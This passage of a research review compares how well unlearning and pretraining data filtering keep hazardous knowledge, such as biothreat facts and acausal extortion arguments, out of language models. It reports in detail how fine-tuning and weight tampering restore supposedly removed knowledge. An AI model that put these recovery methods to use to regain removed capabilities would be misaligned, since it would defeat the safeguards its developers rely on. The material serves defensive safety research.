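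The same paper tried removing whole academic subjects from Zephyr. Removing economics lowered the economics score from 60.2% to 27.3% and the econometrics score by only about four points. Removing law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%, even though jurisprudence was meant to be kept. The damage to neighbouring subjects evidently depends a lot on which subject is removed, and these results don't show how much removing acausal extortion would damage neighbours such as game theory.

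Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They also applied an early version of RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made. The model's cybersecurity score recovered after they fine-tuned it on the hacking text from the forget set.

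"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced RMU, acknowledged that the method doesn't protect a model with public weights from someone who wants to reteach it the removed knowledge. The paper didn't count this as a failure of the method, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can do the unlearning last, just before release, so nobody outside the company could fine-tune the weights.

### Hidden or erased?

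A model that learns about hacking from text about hacking after unlearning may be learning the subject afresh, as any model would, rather than recovering knowledge it already had. The harder question is whether unlearning erases knowledge from the weights or only suppresses it in the model's outputs.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of erasure. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning erases the answer, the final weights should be the same whichever year was in the training data, apart from random variation between training runs. They write this as

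I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is the mutual information, or how much one of these quantities reveals about the other. If it is zero, even someone with complete access to the weights couldn't work out the year. Measuring this directly would be impractical, so researchers look for indirect signs that some information is left.

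Very little training can bring the knowledge back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the public version of Zephyr with RMU applied. They measured 64.4% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and 29.9% for the unlearned one. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on just ten examples from a retain set, which contains biology that nobody wanted to remove, raised its accuracy to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss. With 1,000 such examples, the recovery was complete.

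Ten passages of permitted biology can't contain the answers to over a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights. The paper calls the ten examples unrelated, and they don't overlap with the forget set. But they are still about biology, and a model might need some exposure to the subject before the knowledge returns.

Łucki and colleagues made the same comparison with two other methods. The first, negative preference optimization (NPO), is an unlearning method that trains the model away from unwanted answers. The second, ordinary safety training, taught the model to refuse questions on the hazardous topics but didn't try to remove the knowledge. They scored every model by which of the four options it gave the highest probability, so that they wouldn't mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

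After ten examples, the safety-trained model rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, recovering about 80% of what it had lost. The NPO model rose from 29.5% to 52.7%, recovering about two thirds. The RMU model therefore recovered more than a model that had only learned to refuse. The NPO model recovered the least, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, but NPO had also lowered its general knowledge score by six points before it saw any of the examples.

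Deeb and Roger's experiment is better designed to separate memory from new learning. They use facts that are independent of each other, so knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They divide each set of 785 questions into five equal groups, make the model unlearn all five, fine-tune it on four, and test it on the fifth. A model that has lost the fifth group shouldn't recover it, because the other four don't contain the answers.

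They ran this on Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion weights, using dates of historical events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlaps. They tried RMU and two other methods, and measured the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning).

Both accuracies are for the held-out group. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. With the dates, fine-tuning still brought back much of what the model was supposed to forget, even after RMU was made so strong that accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%.

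This experiment would be misleading if practice on the four groups taught the model something useful for the fifth, such as how to answer this type of question. Deeb and Roger checked for this with random birthdays for made-up people. When a model had never seen any of the birthdays, the same fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 31.2% at best, not far above guessing, so practice alone couldn't explain the much larger recoveries.

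The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could test unlearning on them. RMU again only hid the birthdays, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts that a model learns late and from brief training may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. This was a single dataset, and Deeb and Roger take it mainly as a warning that researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works.

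A high recovery rate is hard to explain unless the information was still in the model. But a low rate wouldn't prove that the information had been erased. If a method hid every fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

Both studies covered only a few methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight, using 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3. They tried five ways of prompting each model and six ways of tampering with its weights or activations. The table shows the best version from each method and its scores on the WMDP biology questions before and after the most effective kind of tampering. The last column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

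| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the most effective tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
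| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 64% | 7.8 |

Seven of the eight methods lost most of their effect under tampering. Erasure of language memory had the lowest score after unlearning and the highest after tampering, so a low score after unlearning is a poor guide to how long the knowledge will stay suppressed. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring knowledge, and Che and colleagues report that it can undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The tampering column shows the worst result across six attacks, which is the right measure if somebody is attacking the model but may overstate how much knowledge an ordinary owner would bring back by accident.

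### Attempts to make the removal last

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, describes one explanation for such quick recovery, which is that NPO leaves the model with weights where a small change in almost any direction makes it show more of the forget set again. Some researchers therefore train the model against the worst small change they can simulate, hoping to find weights that can change slightly without the knowledge returning.

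TAR is a more ambitious attempt at the same thing. Its developers wanted models with public weights to stay safe even when strangers fine-tuned them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claims that TAR was the first method to hold up under the paper's own set of attacks, and concludes that progress on the problem is achievable.

In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR was the only method that resisted tampering at all well, with the model's biology score rising from 28% to 36%. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so it would have little practical use. TAR does seem to make relearning harder, and not only by damaging the model, since gradient difference harmed conversation almost as badly and that model's biology score still went back up to 67%.

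Łucki and colleagues note that TAR prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. Deeb and Roger point out that, according to the TAR paper itself, the method is vulnerable to a common kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. They also tested representation noising, another method meant to resist fine-tuning, on a model supplied by its developers. By searching more thoroughly for good training settings, they recovered as much as they could get by fine-tuning the original model. Developers of such defences have to guess which kinds of training to defend against, and someone else may try a different kind.

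*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes discarding the old weights. The procedure starts with ordinary unlearning, which leaves a model that no longer shows the unwanted knowledge but probably still holds it. A new model with random weights, the student, then learns to imitate the predictions of this first model, the teacher. If the teacher's predictions never reveal the knowledge, the student cannot learn it, so later fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to recover.

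The experiments used Korean, English and arithmetic. They compared how quickly three models relearned the removed material: the teacher, the student and, as the ideal case, a model trained from the beginning on data without that material. The paper's claim is that distillation makes unlearning more robust.

The drawback is that the method saved little or no compute compared with starting again, because in these experiments the student trained on all of the original pretraining data for as many steps as the original model had. Its advantage over filtering the data is presumably that nobody has to find every relevant passage, because the student learns the teacher's bland response to a passage instead of the passage itself. However, the student might learn from any hints that remain in the teacher's predictions. Arithmetic is also very different from an argument about blackmail, which a teacher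 might reveal in pieces while discussing other things.

Work from 2026 hasn't overturned the earlier findings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still calls lack of robustness the critical problem with current methods, although it relies partly on Deeb and Roger's figure from 2024. According to the paper, these methods lack robustness because they separate the forget set from the retain set mainly along a few dominant directions in the model's activations, and relearning easily reverses these changes. The paper's own method also changes many minor directions, and it reports that those changes largely survive relearning. This would be a real improvement if other researchers confirmed it with their own attacks, but TAR also looked good in its developers' tests.

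The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) stood up well to rephrased questions and other attacks through the prompt, but its performance fell when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten data. The tests used TOFU, a set of fictitious facts. Deeb and Roger thought this sort of material would make unlearning look better than it is.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still lists Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, as the one to use with WMDP. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, and it isn't obvious which way this would change the results. A model that learns better might recover the knowledge from fewer hints, but it might also be easier for an unlearning method to identify what to remove.

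### How acausal extortion might come back by accident

Suppose a company makes its model unlearn acausal extortion, using forum posts on the subject as the forget set and ordinary game theory and philosophy as the retain set. It later trains the model to be a tutor, as in the earlier example, but this time on philosophy papers and game theory textbooks that never mention acausal extortion.

Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's dangerous biology knowledge by fine-tuning it on ten examples of permitted biology. If unlearning works the same way for acausal extortion, fine-tuning the tutor on game theory might bring that knowledge back. This is an inference from a different subject, but companies routinely fine-tune models on neighbouring subjects with far more than ten examples.

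The effect could be weaker when a company fine-tunes a model, because the researchers were trying to bring the knowledge back and a company wouldn't be. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (how much each step changes the weights) and kept the one that recovered the most. The subject of the new text may also matter. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on biology papers was much more effective than fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, and when they sorted their attacks by similarity, the Wikipedia fine-tuning was grouped with certain prompt-based attacks instead. Fine-tuning a model on cookery might therefore carry little risk. Game theory is much closer to acausal extortion than Wikipedia is to bioweapons, so a game theory tutor looks like one of the riskier products to build.

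A model could also regain knowledge of acausal extortion by working it out from related ideas, which was not possible with the dates Deeb and Roger tested. Learning other dates doesn't help a model work out when the World Health Organization began, but a model that relearns how a player reasons about its copy, and how threats work, has much of what it needs to work out the rest. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't suit abilities such as coding for a similar reason, since practice on one part helps with the others. A researcher who saw the tutor explain acausal extortion might be unable to tell whether it had recovered the old knowledge or worked the idea out again, but in either case a model that was protected by its ignorance would have lost that protection.

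In the simple model of when a threat is worth making, this is the row in which the target regains its knowledge and the threat becomes worth making again. Unlearning did not teach the target to refuse, and its developers may still believe it is protected.

Developers could reduce the danger by following Li and colleagues' advice to unlearn last. They would repeat the removal after every later round of training, then fine-tune a spare copy on game theory to see what knowledge returns. This is a reasonable precaution for a company that keeps the weights private. It wouldn't help with a model whose weights are public or that customers can fine-tune, because someone else would do the last round of training.

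## Filtering before training and how long its effect lasts

Unlearning tends to leave knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can recover it. A model that has never read the relevant text would have to learn that knowledge from scratch. The effects of filtering pretraining data should therefore last longer than those of unlearning, provided the filter catches nearly all of the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents. A developer who discovers a gap after training has to train the model again or fall back on unlearning.

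### A filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether filtering can protect a model with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. The filtering targeted the knowledge needed to answer the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to test RMU.

O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist by having a language model list the key terms in the 24,453 documents of WMDP's forget set for biology. A program then searched the training corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the corpus, went directly into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model they had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell biothreat papers from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier might let through a page on kitchen hygiene that mentions pathogens. Filtering took less than 1%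 of the computing needed to train the model on the filtered data.

They used the classifier sparingly because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through. Their strong filter didn't use it at all and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised material. Their weak filter differed only in the final phase, where it kept blocklisted documents that the classifier labelled harmless and removed 4.96%.

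They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeated a little of the filtered text for the models trained on it, so that every model got the same amount of training.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge. Picking the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%, far above chance. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a cloze test, which presents each possible answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, so the model can't compare the options.

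On the cloze test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. So before any tampering, filtering had no clear advantage over a good method applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of ability outside biology from filtering.

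### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to teach the models what had been filtered out. They fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP forget set, a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout this attack, which used more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Che and colleagues, by contrast, needed no more than 16 steps to undo leading unlearning methods.

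O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what a company might do by accident. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change, as one would expect if those models had no knowledge to recover. Wikipedia is a fairly mild test, though. A company is more likely to weaken these protections by fine-tuning on a related subject.

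O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more for very little extra money. They think getting good training text may be harder. Judging by what WMDP cost, they guess that collecting suitable text could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. But they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

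O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the ignorance harder to reverse by adding false documents about biothreats to the final phase of training. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and another replaced the content with constant references to school-level cell biology. Models trained on these documents were perhaps slightly slower to learn the real material later, but the documents often raised their biothreat scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Whether the same would happen with acausal extortion is a guess, but if it did, a developer who replaced the filtered material with deliberately bad arguments about distant blackmailers might only make the model more familiar with the subject.

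These results cover one subject and one size of model. The models weren't chatbots and were weaker than other public models of similar size. A better attack might have succeeded, since a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, but doubt that it works for broad tendencies such as writing abusive text.

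### Choosing what to remove

A filter's effectiveness depends on how it identifies harmful text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of suspicious terms. Another used two language models, one of them trained on harmful documents, and flagged any text that this model predicted much better than the other did. The method that needed the most compute used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large and capable model, to judge each document against written rules.

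They scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, scoring 0.96 out of a possible 1. A much smaller model with special training came next, with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check.

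The second check made the filtering worse, and the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because their test documents, which Claude had written, differed too much from the real web pages in the corpus. Anyone building a filter for acausal extortion would probably face the same problem, since there are few real examples to test it on and a language model would have to write the rest.

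The small model alone worked better. At their chosen threshold it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they count this as a loss of one third of what the model knew:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or computer code. The results for mathematics were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. A reduction of a third is modest, and the unfiltered model wasn't far above chance. They left it to later work to test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

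They also suggested, but didn't test, a use for filtering that is closer to the acausal proposal than removing weapons knowledge is. Developers could filter out research papers describing how an AI might deceive or sabotage its makers, so that a model would be less able to do these things and perhaps less likely to try.

### Hiding words instead of documents

A document filter will miss a sentence about a hazardous subject in a document about something else, and a model can learn from such passages. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from snippets in a few of the English documents it was trained on. Acausal extortion could easily get into a corpus in the same way, as a joke about the basilisk halfway down a long thread on another topic.

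Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, called loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces those words with a blank marker, so they never appear in the input.

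Single words are hard to label because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a large model's activations into thousands of features, and had another model pick out the features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a smaller classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

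They measured most of the effect by text loss, which is how badly a model predicts a passage. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. Rathi and Radford worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers as each filtered one. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With token removal, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th.

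This 7,000-fold loss of efficiency measures how little the model learned about medicine during pretraining, not how much more fine-tuning someone would need to teach it medicine later. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, and one said that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

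To test durability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical research papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, a model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one with RMU, an unlearning method. Loss masking needed three times as many as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Their claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning therefore applies to token removal but not to document filtering.

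Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of pretraining compute, after both filtering and RMU, though the decline was steeper for RMU. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model is very small by 2026 standards, also warn that the benefits of filtering might reverse at some point if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### When some of the labels are wrong

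Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to flag far more text helped, because it then removed nearly all the medical text and most of everything else. A large enough model could still learn the other subjects from what was left, although it performed worse on all subjects.

Knowledge localization handles mistakes differently, by training on the unwanted text but confining what the model learns from it to a part that developers can delete. The approach goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tested it on a model with 0.7 billion weights by confining learning from 20 virology-related tokens to a small reserved part of the model. After the researchers deleted this part and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher on WMDP biology text and 0.032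 higher on ordinary educational web pages.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. They reserve a few weights in every layer and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text with a confident "unwanted" label can change only the reserved weights.
- For text with a confident "harmless" label, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
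- Text with no confident label trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the reserved weights are set to zero. The hope is that unlabeled unwanted text will also mostly change these weights during training, because the model already uses them for that subject.

They tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving 20% of it unlabelled. The unlabelled stories came to 144 million tokens, but after the deletion the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

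They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their localization method left less knowledge of biology than filtering did, but it used 5 to 6% more computing. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, half of them about biology, until each one's loss on biology matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the model with RMU, 85 million for a model trained without the biology articles, and 92 million for one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Localization also took 92 million, so its effect lasted as long as the stricter filter's, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

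### Training against the removed text

A filter normally discards the documents it catches. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) kept some of them and trained the model to predict them badly while it was still learning from the rest of the data.

They again used medicine as the subject to remove. A classifier ranked educational web pages by medical content, and they dropped the highest-ranked documents until these accounted for 20% of the corpus. This caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set, along with a great deal that wasn't medical. They then trained normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction, using the most medical documents from the discarded pile. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

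ordinary step: weights ← weights − η × (slope of the loss on kept text)

suppression step: weights ← weights + cη × (slope of the loss on medical text),

where η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. The minus sign makes kept text easier to predict and the plus sign makes medical text harder. The extra steps add about 2% to the computing.

Running training backwards was a poor way to remove Harry Potter, but here the 50 normal steps that follow give the model a chance to repair the damage to ordinary language. The timing seems essential. A model with 521 million weights needed 13.5 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi trained a finished model backwards in a similar way on the same documents, it needed only 1.06 times as much.

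The next table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed before it predicted PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU column is for models that had both filtering and RMU.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
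| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER multiplied the amount of fine-tuning needed by about 20, and its lead over filtering grew with each increase in model size. RMU added little. Immediately after treatment, the largest RMU model's loss on PubMed was 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone, but almost all of this difference disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps. A high loss before fine-tuning, like a low exam score after unlearning, therefore doesn't show that the knowledge will stay removed.

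DETER damages a model's knowledge of related subjects more than filtering does. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, and DETER raised it by 0.59. The loss on other questions rose by 0.03 with filtering alone and by 0.16 with DETER. Starting the suppression later in training made the suppressed knowledge harder to restore, but in the 521-million-weight model it also did more harm to knowledge of biology.

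Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even DETER's protection is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model they attacked eventually caught up. They also don't know why suppression works or how much medical knowledge remains in the weights. The DETER model trained against a quarter of the discarded documents, whereas the filtered model never trained on any of them, so the DETER model's weights depend on what those documents contained. That could count as leaving information behind by Deeb and Roger's strict definition of erasure. This might matter to a developer who wants a model to be convincingly ignorant of a threat, not just slow to learn about it.

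### Why 0.10 million and 300 million can both be right

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest test, the filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in two or three training steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted tampering after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. Both figures describe the tamper resistance of filtered models, but the experiments have little else in common. Shilov and colleagues' test of a weaker filter is a useful third case.

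| | O'Brien and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia | About 20 billion tokens of educational web pages |
| Subject to remove | Biothreats | Biology | Medicine |
| Text removed | 8 to 9% of documents (strong filter) | 3.7% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
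| Fine-tuning text | Biothreat-related papers | Wikipedia, half of it biology | PubMed papers |
| Measure | Accuracy on biothreat questions | Loss on Wikipedia biology | Loss on PubMed papers |
| Outcome | Resistant until the attack ended at 305 million tokens | Caught up after 85 million | Caught up after 0.10 million |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, including their headings, citations and stock phrases, before it learns any medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with it partly by learning the style of PubMed papers. The filtered model also had little to catch up on. Its loss was only 0.21 higher, which means it gave correct tokens about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model did, on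 a geometric average.

Glarou and Jaggi tested the filtered models on questions from medical exams and similar sources once fine-tuning had brought them level with the unfiltered models at predicting PubMed papers. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss on the correct answers that was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Once it had caught up on PubMed papers, the gap was 1.54. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens was therefore enough to restore the models' ability to predict medical papers but not the knowledge that an exam would test, which is much closer to what O'Brien and colleagues measured.

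Shilov and colleagues also measured text loss, but their filtered model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia, which they also used for the test and the fine-tuning, so there was no new style to learn. Its training data also included about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The filtered model needed more than half that amount, which is roughly what one would expect from a model learning a subject for the first time.

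The subject being filtered and how much the filter removes also matter. Medicine is broad, and a model can learn much of its vocabulary from pages on biology, psychology or health policy that stay in the corpus. The WMDP questions ask about narrow technical points, and O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist also removed most of the ordinary biology around them, so their models probably had less to build on. Size also makes catching up harder, because an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion weights and far more training sets a higher standard.

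The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate at which each model recovered fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report using one rate throughout, although they say they made their attacks as strong as they could. O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack at 305 million tokens, so their experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would have caught up after 400 million tokens or 40 billion.

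The raw counts therefore can't be compared between papers, but comparisons within each paper are more informative. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the weaker filter lasted 6.5 times as long as RMU. In Rathi and Radford's, a filter that removed documents lasted 1.5 times as long, and one that removed tokens lasted 13 times as long. O'Brien and colleagues' filter lasted more than ten times as long as circuit breaking. Filtering lasted longer in all of these comparisons, though the size of the advantage varied a lot.

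"More durable" means that a filtered model needs more training on the unwanted subject than an unlearned one to do equally well on a particular test. It doesn't mean that the model is bad at learning the subject. It also doesn't describe what the model can do when the knowledge is in its prompt, a case in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave no protection.

For the company that wants to sell a game theory tutor, filtering looks more promising than unlearning. If acausal extortion behaves like biology, which nobody has tested, training on a few textbooks couldn't uncover a hidden copy of the argument, because the model wouldn't contain one. But deliberately teaching the model about acausal extortion would be easier than the attack O'Brien and colleagues imagined. They hoped that the cost of collecting good training text would slow an attacker down, but the main texts on acausal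 extortion are forum posts and wiki articles that anyone can copy for free.

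## How acausal reasoning differs from biology as a target for removal

O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept knowledge of biothreats out of models even through long fine-tuning. Whether a filter could work as well against acausal extortion depends partly on how the two subjects differ. Everything below about removing acausal texts is inferred from evidence on other subjects.

### Where to draw the line

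Anyone who deploys a filter has to say precisely what it should remove, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by taking an existing benchmark, WMDP, as their target. A developer who wanted to remove acausal extortion would have no benchmark to borrow. The candidate text falls roughly into three layers:

| Layer | Examples | What the model loses without it |
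|---|---|---|
| Explicit extortion arguments | Roko's post, discussions of it, the story of Alice and Bob | A piece of internet history, and the ability to reassure people who are frightened by it |
| Adjacent material | Acausal trade, Newcomb's problem, simulation arguments, Pascal's mugging | Much of decision theory, and skill at cooperating with copies and good predictors |
| Prerequisites | Game theory, blackmail, predicting other minds | Large parts of economics, law and fiction, and ordinary social understanding |

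Simulation arguments concern whether one is living in a computer simulation, a question TOM considered when it worried about EGBERT. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens harm so great that even a tiny chance he means it seems to justify giving him your wallet.

Newcomb's problem shows how little separates adjacent material from an explicit threat. A predictor offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the player makes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only the closed box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the player should take only the closed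 box whenever p is above 0.5005.

Now suppose that the player has $1,000 and a house worth $1 million, and the predictor burns the house down if it foresaw that he would keep the cash. If the predictor's accuracy is p, giving up the money has an expected value of −(1 − p) × $1,000,000, and keeping it has an expected value of $1,000 − p × $1,000,000. Giving up the money again has the higher expected value when p is above 0.5005. A filter for explicit extortion has to remove this example but keep Newcomb's problem, although the arithmetic is the same. The threat also requires the predictor to have a reason to burn the house, but a student who understands Newcomb's problem already understands most of the reasoning.

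Removing only the explicit arguments would lose very little of value. People who have written about this disagree about whether to remove the adjacent material too. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry suggests that an AI would be safer if it couldn't consider logical decision theories at all, which would require removing that material. Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper want to add good text on these subjects to the corpus. Nobody could remove the prerequisites and still have a useful assistant, since almost any novel in which one character guesses what another will do gives a model practice at predicting other minds.

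Glarou and Jaggi point out that removing more of a target also removes more of what a developer wants to keep. When they filtered out medicine, nearly all the damage was to biology, the most closely related subject. The subject closest to acausal extortion is decision theory, which the usual tests of general knowledge barely cover, so a developer could do a lot of damage there without seeing any change in the scores.

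### The base rate

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents, 500 of which set out an acausal extortion argument. Both numbers are invented, and the true count could be quite different. Suppose also that a classifier finds 99% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents.

| | Explicit documents | All other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 495 | about 500,000 |
| Kept | 5 | about 499.5 million |

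Only about one in a thousand of the removed documents is about acausal extortion. This classifier scores about 0.002 out of 1 on the F1 measure that Chen and colleagues used, but it removes only 0.1% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 84 times that share without obvious harm outside biology. Low precision is therefore acceptable if the wrongly removed documents are spread across the corpus.

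A classifier will probably make most of its mistakes on documents that resemble the target. Suppose, for illustration, that the corpus contains 50,000 documents on decision theory. Deleting all of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the classifier's false-positive rate. The developer would have removed this related material along with the explicit arguments they were targeting, and the error rate would still look excellent.

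A recall of 99% is also hard to establish with so few real examples. Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 100 explicit documents and it misses one. A classifier that really misses 4% would do at least that well about 9% of the time, and it would leave 20 documents in the corpus instead of 5. The misses would also cluster in jokes, short stories and languages that the developer forgot to check.

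### Canary strings and removing whole sites

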